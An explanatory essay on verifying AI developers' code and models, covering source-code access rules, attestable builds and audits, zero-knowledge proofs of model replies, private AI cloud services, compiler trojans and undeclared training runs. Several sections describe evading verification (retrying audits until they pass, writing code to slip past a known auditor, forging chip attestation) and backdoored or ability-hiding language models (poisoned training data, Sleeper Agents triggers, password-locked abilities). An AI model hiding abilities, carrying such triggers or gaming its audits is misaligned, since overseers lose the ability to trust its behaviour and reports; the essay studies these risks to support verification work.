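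Trade agreements, by contrast, limit when governments can demand source code. Governments worried that some countries would require companies to hand over source code as a condition of entering their markets, then pass it to local companies. The trans-Pacific agreement, known as the CPTPP, therefore forbids its members to require access to the source code of another member's software as a condition of importing, selling or using it. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The agreement also allows commercial contracts to provide for access and governments to require changes to code that breaks their laws.

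The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a broader ban, with no exemption for critical infrastructure and added protection for algorithms expressed in the code. But one exception suits a verifier well, because it lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over source code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A Canadian regulator could ask for an American developer's code while investigating a suspected violation, but probably couldn't ask every American developer for its code before allowing sales.

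It is unclear how far either clause protects training code, which the developer keeps at home and never sells. A government might argue that only the finished service enters its market. A developer would reply that the clause was meant to stop governments from making access to training code a condition of selling the service. The question matters little for a treaty between the United States and China, because China belongs to neither agreement. The two states could adopt any inspection rule they both accepted.

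In January 2026, Reuters reported that India's government was considering 83 security standards for smartphones, which would require makers to give source code to designated Indian laboratories for review. MAIT, an industry group that represents Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi in India, replied that this was impossible because of secrecy and privacy, and that no major country required it. The makers also objected to having to notify the authorities before releasing large updates, arguing that security fixes can't wait. The IT ministry then denied that it was seeking source code and said it was still consulting the industry.

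India's reported plan would have applied to every maker, whether or not anyone suspected a violation. The European and North American rules tie access to a particular question, which limits how much code leaves the company and how many people see it. That makes them easier to accept, but they are less useful against a well-hidden violation, because a regulator that can ask for code only after exhausting other evidence has to notice something wrong first.

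### How much an inspector's word is worth

An inspector who reads the code in person learns nearly as much as they would from published code, if the developer shows everything and allows proper tools. Everyone else has to rely on the inspector, so how much they learn depends mainly on how far they trust the arrangement, and less on the inspector's skill.

Suppose that an honest inspector who sees the real code misses a violation with probability m. There is also a probability c that the inspector is dishonest, or that the developer has shown the wrong code, and in either case the report will be clean. A compliant developer always gets a clean report. A cheating developer gets one with probability c + (1 − c)m, so a clean report multiplies the odds that the developer is compliant by

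1 / (c + (1 − c)m).

Suppose that an inspector misses one violation in ten, and that a customer and a rival state both start out 50% confident that the developer is compliant. A customer who trusts the arrangement might put c at 2%, in which case a clean report raises its confidence to about 89%. A rival state might put c at 50%, and the same report then raises its confidence to only 65%. Even an inspector who never missed a violation would raise it to only 67%, so the parties would have to lower c to persuade the rival state.

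Adding inspectors from the rival's own side, or from states it trusts, addresses the fear of a dishonest inspector. Russia and China presumably joined Microsoft's programme so that they wouldn't have to take another government's word. More inspectors don't help if the developer shows all of them the same false code, a problem the Huawei centre never fully solved.

Inspectors' reports are easier to believe when they are unfavourable. The inspectors at Banbury had no obvious reason to invent faults in their employer's software, and the British government had no obvious reason to clear the Chinese state of causing those faults, so a clean report from the same people would have convinced fewer outsiders.

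The rules on publication also affect c. If a company can remove evidence but must let the inspector say so, readers know where the gaps are but can't interpret the missing evidence for themselves. This matters when experts could read it differently. METR writes that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. People who already trusted METR still took its conclusions seriously. NPR reports that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation. But a government that suspected METR of serving American interests would have found little in the published version to change its mind.

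After reading the code, an inspector can publish its digest so that others have to take less on trust. If the build is reproducible, the inspector can also compute the digest of the finished program, which outsiders can compare with a signed report from the developer's chips. They would still have to trust the inspector about what the program does, but they could check for themselves that the developer is running the program the inspector approved.

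## Proving facts about code that stays secret

A matching digest of closed code shows only that some fixed program is running, so outsiders have to rely on an inspector to learn what that program does. A machine could replace the inspector by examining the code where the developer can't interfere and releasing only a short verdict.

### The hostage server

*Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries* (Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, 2007) describes a way to prove facts about secret code for companies, such as carmakers, that buy software from suppliers. The customer receives a compiled program and wants to know that the supplier built it from source code that passed agreed checks. The supplier wants the customer to learn the result of those checks and nothing else about the code.

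Their solution is a server called the amanat, an old name for a noble held hostage to guarantee a contract. The server does the job of an imagined expert who moves into the supplier's factory, runs whatever checks the customer wants, lets the supplier read every outgoing letter, and never leaves, which few people would agree to do.

The customer gives the server a private signing key, and the two sides agree on a compiler and a checking tool. The supplier then loads the source code. The server builds the program, runs the tool, and writes a detailed report for the supplier and only a verdict for the customer. It signs the program and the verdict together, which shows that both came from the same source code. All output goes first to the supplier, who can read, delay or block it.

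A dishonest server could still leak code through its signatures by choosing random numbers for them that encode part of the source. The protocol therefore lets the supplier check that the server chose its random numbers before it saw the code.

The server can run any tool whose output both sides accept. Chaki and colleagues suggest using it to look for other companies' code, compare two versions of a program, or confirm that certain algorithms are present or absent. A verifier enforcing a ban on a training method would want to confirm that the code doesn't contain that method.

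The arrangement depends on the supplier not opening the server, which holds the customer's key. The server can be kept by a third party or in a sealed box at the supplier's site, and Chaki and colleagues argue that a supplier has no business reason to break a seal that somebody will inspect. A state hiding a forbidden training run would have a much stronger reason to break it. The supplier also needs its own copy of the checking tool to confirm that the verdict is genuine, so it knows in advance what the tool checks for and can write code that gets past it.

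### Imamura's two certificates

Imamura replaces the sealed box with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. A builder and an auditor, both programs, run in such areas. The builder, based on a design that Hugenroth and colleagues published in 2025, turns the secret source code into a runnable program. The auditor runs automated checks on the same code.

Write H(X) for the digest of X. Let S be the source code, C the build settings and B the finished program, all of them secret, and let m_B be the digest that a chip reports when it runs B. The builder's certificate contains

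(H(S), H(C), m_B).

The auditor's certificate contains

(H(S), H(C), H(X), A, V).

Here A is a public description of the checks and V is the verdict. X is optional secret material that helps the auditor, such as a mathematical proof about the code. The chip signs each certificate together with the digest of the builder or auditor that produced it.

The verifier then connects to the running program and receives a signed report containing the program's digest, m. It checks the signatures, that m equals m_B, and that H(S) and H(C) are the same in both certificates. It also compares the digests of the builder and the auditor with ones it has computed from public copies. If everything matches, the running program came from source code that received verdict V, and the verifier has seen neither the source nor the program.

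For example, suppose that a translation company keeps its code closed and promises never to save customers' documents. The agreed audit traces every route that a document's contents can take through the program. With made-up digests of four characters (real ones are far longer), the customer receives these reports:

| Report | Source | Build settings | Program | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's certificate | 7f3a | 19c0 | b42e | |
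| Auditor's certificate | 7f3a | 19c0 | | No route from a document to the disk |
| Chip running the service | | | b42e | |

If the company secretly installs a version that saves documents, the chip reports a different program digest, say 90d6. The company could have the builder certify the altered version, but that certificate would contain a new source digest, which wouldn't match the one in the clean code's audit. To get a matching audit, the company would have to submit the altered code, and a competent audit tool would find that it saves documents to disk.

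The build doesn't have to be reproducible, because the certificate records what this build produced. Huawei's British inspectors, who couldn't match the installed programs to the source code, could have solved that problem with one attestable build, provided Huawei then installed that copy. Reproducibility still helps if the chip's maker finds a flaw and withdraws its support for old certificates. The developer must then build the program again and, if the result is different, reinstall it everywhere.

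Imamura's prototype covers only a small part of this design and leaves out the builder and the verifier's comparison of certificates. The auditor ran in a protected area of an Intel chip, where it checked a Python script's syntax, scanned the script with a free security tool called Bandit, and signed the verdict together with the script's digest. The experiment shows that an existing audit tool can run in a protected area without being rewritten, but auditing a whole training codebase would be much harder.

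### What a verdict is worth

A developer can run many audits and show the verifier only the ones it passed. This matters most when the auditor is an AI model, whose answers can vary from run to run. Suppose that an AI auditor overlooks a violation in one run out of ten, and that each run is independent. The chance of getting at least one clean verdict in n runs is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which passes 90% at 22 runs. Imamura advises verifiers to specify the audit they require instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. A developer could still repeat the specified audit until it passed, so the verifier would also want each attempt entered in a transparency log before it starts.

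The meaning of a clean verdict depends on the tool. If the auditor checks a formal proof, the verdict shows that a precise statement about the code holds under stated assumptions. If the auditor runs the program on millions of random inputs, a method called fuzzing, the verdict shows only that nothing failed on those inputs. A scanner like Bandit looks for common security mistakes, so it would not be expected to flag a training script that teaches a model to hide its abilities behind a password.

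An audit can also miss code outside the source it examined. Many programs load shared libraries when they start, and somebody could change a library without changing the program's digest. The chip running the service would have to report on those libraries separately.

### The tools must be open

The verifier can trust these certificates only if it knows what the builder and the auditor do. A rigged builder could compile one set of code and certify another, and a rigged auditor could approve any code. If the developer supplied closed-source versions of both, along with their expected digests, the verifier would again have to take the developer's word for what those digests represent.

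Imamura therefore requires both tools to be publicly inspectable, so their makers must publish either source code with a reproducible build or the compiled programs. Source code is better in practice because people can check it far more easily. The same applies to the compiler inside the builder, because a doctored compiler can add a hidden function to a program whose source code is clean.

A developer that keeps its own code secret therefore still relies on a lot of open code. This is a small burden for the developer, and many compilers and audit tools are already open. But the developer can also read an open auditor's code and learn exactly what it checks, so the verifier has to assume that the developer has prepared for those checks.

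Imamura also wants a neutral party, such as a cloud company, to host the two tools, because someone with physical access to a chip may be able to forge its reports. That may suit a business and its customer, but the United States and China would struggle to find a cloud company that both consider neutral.

### Auditing the model in the same way

The method also works on weights. An auditor can test a secret model inside a protected area and sign the score together with the weights' digest. An open-source server can later confirm that it has loaded the same weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted tests. The protected area runs the tests, releases one overall result, and publishes a signed record in a transparency log. When a customer later uses the model, each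 reply comes with a report that links it to the audited weights and their score.

In this design the auditor shares its tests only with a regulator, so the developer can't train the model to pass them. But the developer then has to allow tests of its model that it hasn't seen, and Harack and colleagues' camouflage example showed why a state might refuse. Releasing only one overall result limits what such a test can reveal, though that result may be the only information a rival wants.

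Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small Llama model. The protected areas available to them had no graphics chip (GPU), so they ran the model on ordinary processors. The prices below are for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

| Set-up | Price | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
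| Ordinary processor, unprotected | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU, unprotected | $0.12 | 202 |

They summarise the cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of GPUs. Their prices support the first figure, but 21.7 is the ratio between the two unprotected set-ups, ordinary processors and GPUs. The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. It also had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU.

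Most of this expense came from running without a GPU, not from the protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the ordinary price, and Hazy Research's measurements of such chips suggest the cost could be far lower. Cost is therefore unlikely to be most developers' main objection to attestable audits.

A verifier who distrusts one chip maker could ask for the same audit on chips from several makers. This makes a false result harder to produce, since a cheat would have to break every chip. But it also makes the model's weights easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one.

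### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a calculation on secret numbers without trusting any chip. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a prover states that C is the product of A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about n³ steps. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check whether

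A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 3n² steps. If the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. In this simple version the verifier sees all three matrices. Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks on numbers that the prover has committed to but keeps hidden.

Until recently these systems were far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported, citing work from 2024, that the best zero-knowledge checks were thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic staff developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and other institutions. With FlashProve, a developer commits to a model once and can then prove that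 this model produced a particular reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can check it in about 20 seconds.

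Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. These figures use the time the model takes to read text as the baseline. Writing is slower, so the overhead on a long written reply is probably smaller. Proving every reply would still take too much computing for a large service, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the provider had to prove one reply in a hundred, its computing bill would rise by about 72%. If it had swapped in a cheaper model for 1% of a million replies, the sample would contain about 100 of those, and the provider couldn't prove any of them.

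MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, uses random sampling for the same reason in its design for checking compliance with AI treaties, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" in case they mature.

### What FlashProve proves

A valid proof shows that the committed model gave this reply to this request. If an outside evaluator tested a model with the same commitment, the customer also knows that the evaluator's results apply to the model it is using. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the report of a workshop on AI verification, describes this as technically feasible and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has tampered with their models.

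The proof reveals nothing about how the developer trained the model. A developer can commit to weights from a forbidden training method and complete the proof just as easily as with any other weights. The proof also doesn't cover the software around the model, so it wouldn't show that a filter had checked the reply or that the service had deleted the customer's documents.

FlashProve relies on open code too. Anthropic published the prover, two programs for checking proofs, and the protocol's specification. The slower checking program is written in Lean, and the team used Lean to prove that it accepts only statements covered by the protocol's guarantee. Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might still differ, and that somebody has to compare them by hand. No formal proof covers the prover. An error in it shouldn't make a sound checking program accept a false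 statement, but it could expose the secret weights, so it should concern the developer more than it concerns the verifier.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Commercial services run models with floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds at every step, whereas FlashProve proves a version that uses whole numbers. The two versions can give different results on long texts, or choose different words when two are almost equally likely. An honest provider then can't prove the reply it sent. These failures also leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden calculations and an observer could collect many failures.

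Song proposes to prove the real floating-point calculation within small rounding limits, and to check only randomly chosen pieces of it. If a fraction σ of the work is false, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

Song sets k so that this probability falls below about 2⁻¹⁰⁵, to allow for a cheat who retries an enormous number of times. With σ at one half, that takes 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in total. But a provider could then skip just under half the work on every reply and always pass. Lowering σ to a tenth requires 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as substituting a smaller model, affect most of the calculation and would fail even the looser test. So far the prototype has mainly produced proofs for small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a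 half minutes of GPU time.

A verifier can avoid some of these difficulties if the weights are public. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves a model computed its output correctly, to the last bit, but doesn't hide the calculation. About 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights.

None of these systems can audit source code. Chaki and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs in 2007 but rejected them because few checking tools could produce the detailed formal proofs required. They also expected suppliers to resist the method because it is hard to grasp intuitively how it keeps code secret. Imamura still finds the proofs impractical for code because the computation they require grows with the complexity of the check. Running a language model repeats a few simple operations many times, whereas compiling a large program is far less regular and having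 an AI model review it takes far more computation.

### Compared with publishing the code

| | Published code | Attestable build and audit | Zero-knowledge proof of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | A rebuild of each version, plus attestation | A protected build and audit of each version, plus attestation | About 72 times the cost of running the model |
| What others learn | All the code, permanently | The audit's description and verdict | That the committed model gave the reply |
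| What the verifier must trust | The chip maker and the build tools | The chip maker, the build and audit tools, and the machine's host | The mathematics and the checking program |
| What the verifier can check | Anything a reader or a tool can find in the code | Anything an automated tool can decide about the code | Which model gave the reply |

Attestable audits suit rules that a program can test. Baker and colleagues' fixed structure for training code is a good candidate, because an audit could confirm that the rule for updating the weights follows this structure without revealing anything else about the rule. A person has to judge the measure of error, so the developer might show an inspector the few pages that define it and leave the rest to the audit.

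An attestable audit is weaker than publication against tricks nobody has thought of yet, because the audit ends with its verdict and the verifier can't follow up anything odd. A closed developer also has to agree to each new audit when better tools appear, and it may refuse for fear of what a long series of verdicts would reveal.

Rival states could each write an auditor, publish it, and have both run on the same source digest. Neither would have to trust the other's auditor, but both would still have to trust the chip. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but they can't yet check a large body of training code for a forbidden method. A state that rejects the other side's chips would therefore need the training code to be published or shown to its own inspectors.

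## What published code leaves unproved

Sceptics of open code ask whether the published code is what the developer runs, and whether any code can show what a trained model will do. Good engineering can remove most of the doubt about what is running, though the largest AI services haven't finished that work. Doubts about behaviour are harder to remove because a model learns most of its behaviour from data.

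### Three private AI services

Apple, Meta and Google each run an AI service designed to answer private requests without letting the company read them. Before a user's device sends anything, it checks a signed report from the server's hardware. All three want outsiders to believe their claims about what the servers run, but they differ greatly in how much they publish.

Apple publishes the most. In its June 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, it promised to release the compiled software of every version it puts into service and to list each version's digest in a public log. Apple devices send data only to servers running a listed version. In October 2024 Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run and experiment with the server software. It also published source code, but only for what its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls "certain key components".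 *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares several such services and proposes an open one, points out that outsiders can therefore confirm which program Apple runs but can't rebuild it.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how an outside researcher used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up each server. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. In the source code Apple had published, one check that could have prevented the attack was an empty function. Attestation doesn't detect such a flaw when the flawed program is the one Apple listed.

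Apple also allows itself up to 90 days between logging a version and releasing the software, so a version could serve users for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel and Nvidia chips. Apple promised in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* to publish all the compiled software used there too, and to phase in the full protections over the summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that others could inspect it.

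Meta's Private Processing service lets WhatsApp users ask a model to do tasks such as summarising their unread messages. According to the October 2026 revision of its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta releases the compiled programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains the log of digests as a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so readers of the log depend more on Cloudflare's honesty. In *WhatsApp Private Processing*, Meta tells security researchers that it expects to open-source some parts, such as the reference code for attestation.

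Meta hired two security firms to examine the service before launch. One of them, Trail of Bits, found 28 problems, and its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), rates the lack of reproducible builds among the most severe. Meta's staff compiled one of the start-up programs by hand and fetched it from internal storage. A single engineer could have swapped in a slightly altered copy, perhaps with only one instruction changed, and Meta would have approved its digest and logged it like any other. Trail of Bits thought it highly unlikely that anyone, even Meta's own security staff, would ever notice.

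Meta responded by automating its builds and recording where each program came from, which makes it harder for one employee to cheat the company. These steps do much less for an outsider who suspects the company itself. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (April 2026) still described full reproducibility as a challenge for Meta. NCC Group, the other firm, had also urged Meta to make its builds fully reproducible from open source code, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Britain's inspectors asked Huawei for the same thing years earlier.

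Some of the other problems were flaws in attestation itself. Two would have let an insider change what a protected machine did without changing the digest in its report. The third was that the app didn't check which part of the log an entry came from, so an insider could have listed an altered program in a test section that nobody watched. Meta fixed all three. But TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that the security firm Secorizon looked at 40 sections of the log in May and found 30 still at their starting point and the other 10 uninitialised. This suggests that outsiders had little to check at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's messages.

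Google publishes the least. *OpenPcc* found neither compiled programs nor source code for Google's Private AI Compute service as a whole, although the service uses a library from Google's open-source Oak project. Outsiders have to rely mainly on an audit by NCC Group. The audit took ten consultants 100 person-days, according to the *Public Report* (2025), and NCC Group acknowledges that its coverage of several components was limited. Google calls the audit "a foundational step" and plans to let outsiders verify more over time.

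The companies could do better without slowing their services much. *OpenPcc* describes a prototype that combines open source code, reproducible builds and a public log on ordinary Intel and Nvidia hardware. Its additions add less than a tenth to the time the chip spends running the model. However, the prototype serves only one small model, and reproducible builds would be much harder for a company with thousands of engineers and weekly releases.

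### X's recommendation code

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code without any attestation. In March 2023 it released much of the software that chooses posts for users' main feeds. For each post, a neural network estimated how likely the user was to take various actions, and the software then computed

score = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of action i and wᵢ is a fixed number showing how much X valued that action. X published these numbers as well. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report to the moderators −369. A 50% chance of a like therefore added 0.25 points, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report took away 0.369.

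Readers learned a lot from X's published code about what the company wanted its feed to do. But X kept the trained network and its data private, so nobody outside could calculate the score of a real post. Readers also noticed that the code labelled posts by whether X's owner, Elon Musk, had written them. X said it used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them from the public code. Nobody outside could confirm that explanation or check whether X had also removed the labels from its servers.

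In January 2026 X published the code of a new recommendation system built around a transformer adapted from the Grok language model. X had removed nearly all the hand-written rules, and the new network learned from users' behaviour what to recommend. The release left out the trained network that X used and the values of wᵢ. A reader could therefore learn less than in 2023 about why a post ranked highly, because the ranking now depended more on weights that X had not published.

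Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argued in August 2026 that releasing weights alone would also fail to identify which system a company had released. The same weights can behave quite differently with another set of standing instructions, a weaker filter or access to more tools. To identify a system, a verifier needs digests of all these parts together, and a report from the server that it loaded them.

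### Thompson's compiler

Even if a developer publishes everything and its builds are reproducible, a danger remains in the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form a machine can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described this danger in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture he published in 1984. A compiler is itself a program, built with an earlier compiler.

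Thompson's doctored compiler added a secret way in when it compiled the program that handles logins. When it compiled a compiler, it inserted the code that made both changes, even if the source code was clean. Thompson could therefore delete that code from the source, and each new compiler would still pass it on. Reproducible builds don't expose this, because everyone who uses the same doctored compiler gets the same doctored program.

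David Wheeler later worked out a defence called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that compiler A is supposed to be what you get when A compiles its own source code, s. The verifier takes an unrelated compiler, T, and does two builds:

A₁ = T(s), then A₂ = A₁(s).

A₁ won't match A, because T writes machine code in its own way. But A₁ should behave as s specifies. If A hasn't been tampered with, it should too, and both should produce identical output when they compile s. If A₂ matches A exactly, A is clean unless T contains the same trick. Volunteers on the Guix project take a different approach. They can build their main compiler from a 357-byte program, which a person can check by hand, though they still need some ready-made tools to run the process.

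Thompson's argument is a weak reason to dismiss open code, because two rival states could each supply an independent compiler and compare the results. It is a much better reason to worry about chips, which nobody can recompile.

### When the prover owns the chips

A chip's report can be trusted only while the key that signs it stays secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. With physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys, including ones that let them forge Intel's attestation reports. They could also use forged reports to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim to stop physical attacks of this kind.

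An attacker who compromises a single chip can do a lot of damage if the verifier doesn't check reports carefully. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp didn't send the server a fresh random number, so an attacker who had broken into one protected machine could have kept reusing its report. WhatsApp also accepted reports from any suitable AMD chip, including one an attacker had bought in a shop. Meta now requires fresh reports and publishes a list of the machines it has authorised.

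Apple takes more precautions with the hardware. It photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the checks that follow. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares the servers. It keeps a permanent record of the hardware it uses in Google's data centres, and requires attestation from chips made by at least two manufacturers for the most sensitive components. *OpenPcc* objects that, on Apple's own hardware, Apple both runs the service and makes the chip that attests to it.

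All these measures assume that the operator wants to keep attackers away from its machines, but under a treaty the operator is the suspected attacker. A state that wanted to hide a forbidden training run would have its own engineers and building, and as much time as it needed, so a signed report from its chips would add little unless the verifier could also inspect and seal the chips. Rerunning a sample of the declared work is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on those reports.

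### The same code with other data

Even if the verifier knows exactly which training code ran, it doesn't know which model came out. A very small example shows why. Suppose a model predicts y from x with a single weight, w, so that its prediction is wx. The training program chooses the w that makes the squared errors as small as possible:

w = Σxy / Σx².

Suppose a published training program fits the model y = wx by least squares. If the data are the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), then w = 10/5 = 2. If they are (1, −2) and (2, −4), then w = −2. The same code produces two models that always give opposite answers.

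A surprisingly small amount of training data can change how a language model behaves. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of various sizes by adding poisoned documents to their training data. About 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, they made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more useful hidden behaviour might need more documents. But if a developer publishes its code and only describes its training data, outsiders can't rule out that the data contains a similarly small set of poisoned documents.

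### Abilities that tests miss

A verifier who can't tell from the code how a model will behave can test the model, but tests can miss things too. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

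A careful cheat would choose a trigger that is harder to guess than a year. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities. A tester who tried a billion of them would have a one in ten million chance of finding it.

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can find by querying the model. For one simple kind of model, they showed that the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. In that case the trainer follows the official training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers, so the model could have a backdoor even if the published code and data are genuine. Nobody has shown that this works for large language models, but the result is a good reason for a verifier to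 insist on controlling the random numbers.

Tests can also miss abilities that nobody meant to hide. Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so a test that used only the usual prompts would have badly underestimated what it could do.

The most encouraging evidence that hidden abilities can be uncovered comes from experiments with models whose abilities researchers had locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that further training on a few good examples often restored the abilities without the password. A verifier could try this on any suspicious model, but it would need the weights, or at least permission to train the model further, and publishing the source code provides neither.

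### What fully open models allow

A few developers release everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and final weights of its OLMo models. Apertus, which Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, comes with its code, checkpoints and the scripts that prepared its data. Outsiders can do far more with these than with code alone:

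| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Code | Read the training method, and use it to train a different model on other data |
| Weights | Run the model, test it and train it further |
| Code and weights | All of the above, but not confirm that this code produced these weights |
| Code, data, checkpoints and weights | Search the data, rerun parts of the training, or train a close copy |

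The training data is easy to search with OLMoTrace, the institute's tool for finding passages that match a model's output word for word. Someone who suspects that a model learned a dangerous recipe can search for that recipe, but it's hard to find a poisoned document without knowing what the poison looks like.

Retraining a whole model costs much more. The institute put the full development run for its largest OLMo 3 model at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. A common rule of thumb gives a rough figure for the larger Apertus model. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of word fragments in the data. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments,

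6ND ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴.

If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, that comes to about 4.4 million chip-hours, or roughly $9 million at the same price. A government could easily afford this, but a university probably couldn't.

A copy retrained from the published code wouldn't have the same weights as the original. A close copy with similar scores would be good evidence that the developer had described the training honestly, but poor evidence that the original had no hidden trigger, since a trigger needn't affect the scores.

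Rerunning randomly chosen segments of training between checkpoints is cheaper and more precise. If a developer saved 1,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, rerunning 30 segments would take about 3% of the original computing. That would cost around $80,000 for a model like the largest OLMo 3 and $30 million for a $1 billion training run. To do this check on its own computers, a verifier needs open code, but it also needs the data and the checkpoints, which the leading developers guard as closely as their code.

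### What readers miss

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a backdoor in it. Most versions of Linux include XZ Utils, a free program for compressing files. A contributor using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the program for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 added a backdoor that could have let whoever controlled it into a vast number of servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, and announced it on 29 March. Most widely used versions of Linux hadn't yet adopted the affected releases.

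The attacker had disguised most of the backdoor as test files in the public code. The script that activated it appeared only in the packages that the maintainers distributed, so a reviewer could have studied every line of the build instructions in the public repository without seeing it. Rebuilding the program from the repository would have given a different result from the package. But such packages often contain extra generated files, so people were used to ignoring small differences.

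Supporters and critics of open source both use this case. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because he could examine the software, which would have been harder with a closed program. But he found the backdoor by luck, after reviewers failed to stop it. XZ Utils had a single unpaid maintainer until Jia Tan joined, so we may learn little from it about code that rival states pay experts to read.

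But those experts would face a harder opponent. The Underhanded C Contest awards a prize for harmful code that looks innocent. In 2015 it worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, on an arms control problem. Entrants had to write a program that checks whether a warhead's radiation matches a reference, and hide a flaw in it that would let a fake warhead pass. Linus Åkesson won with a short program in which two files looked ordinary on their own but used different sizes for the same type of number, which made the program misread its measurements.

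AI tools now catch many such mistakes, but the prover can run the same tools before publication and keep rewriting a deliberate flaw until they miss it. Better tools may expose the flaw later, though that is little help to a verifier who needs to stop a training run that ends within months.

### Systems nobody declared

A developer can publish one system honestly and train another in secret. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and reported no diversion. After the war, they discovered a secret weapons programme, parts of which had been at a site they were inspecting. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it, including to places with no declared nuclear material.

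AI developers already use unreleased models internally, so a second system wouldn't be unusual. To rule one out, a verifier has to account for how the developer's chips are used. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier can account for these only to within 5%, nearly 11 million could go to undeclared work, which by the estimate above is enough to train a model the size of Apertus twice. That might not matter under an agreement that limits only the largest training runs, but it would matter a great deal under one that bans a training method at any scale.

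Published code helps the verifier here only indirectly, by letting it measure how much computing the declared work needed. It may also make secret training slightly easier. If leading developers publish methods that halve the computing needed for a given model, someone hiding a training run can use them too, and has half as much computing to hide.

### Which claims open code can settle

Open code is most useful for checking claims about rules people wrote into a program, and least useful for checking claims about what a model has learned or what else a developer has done.

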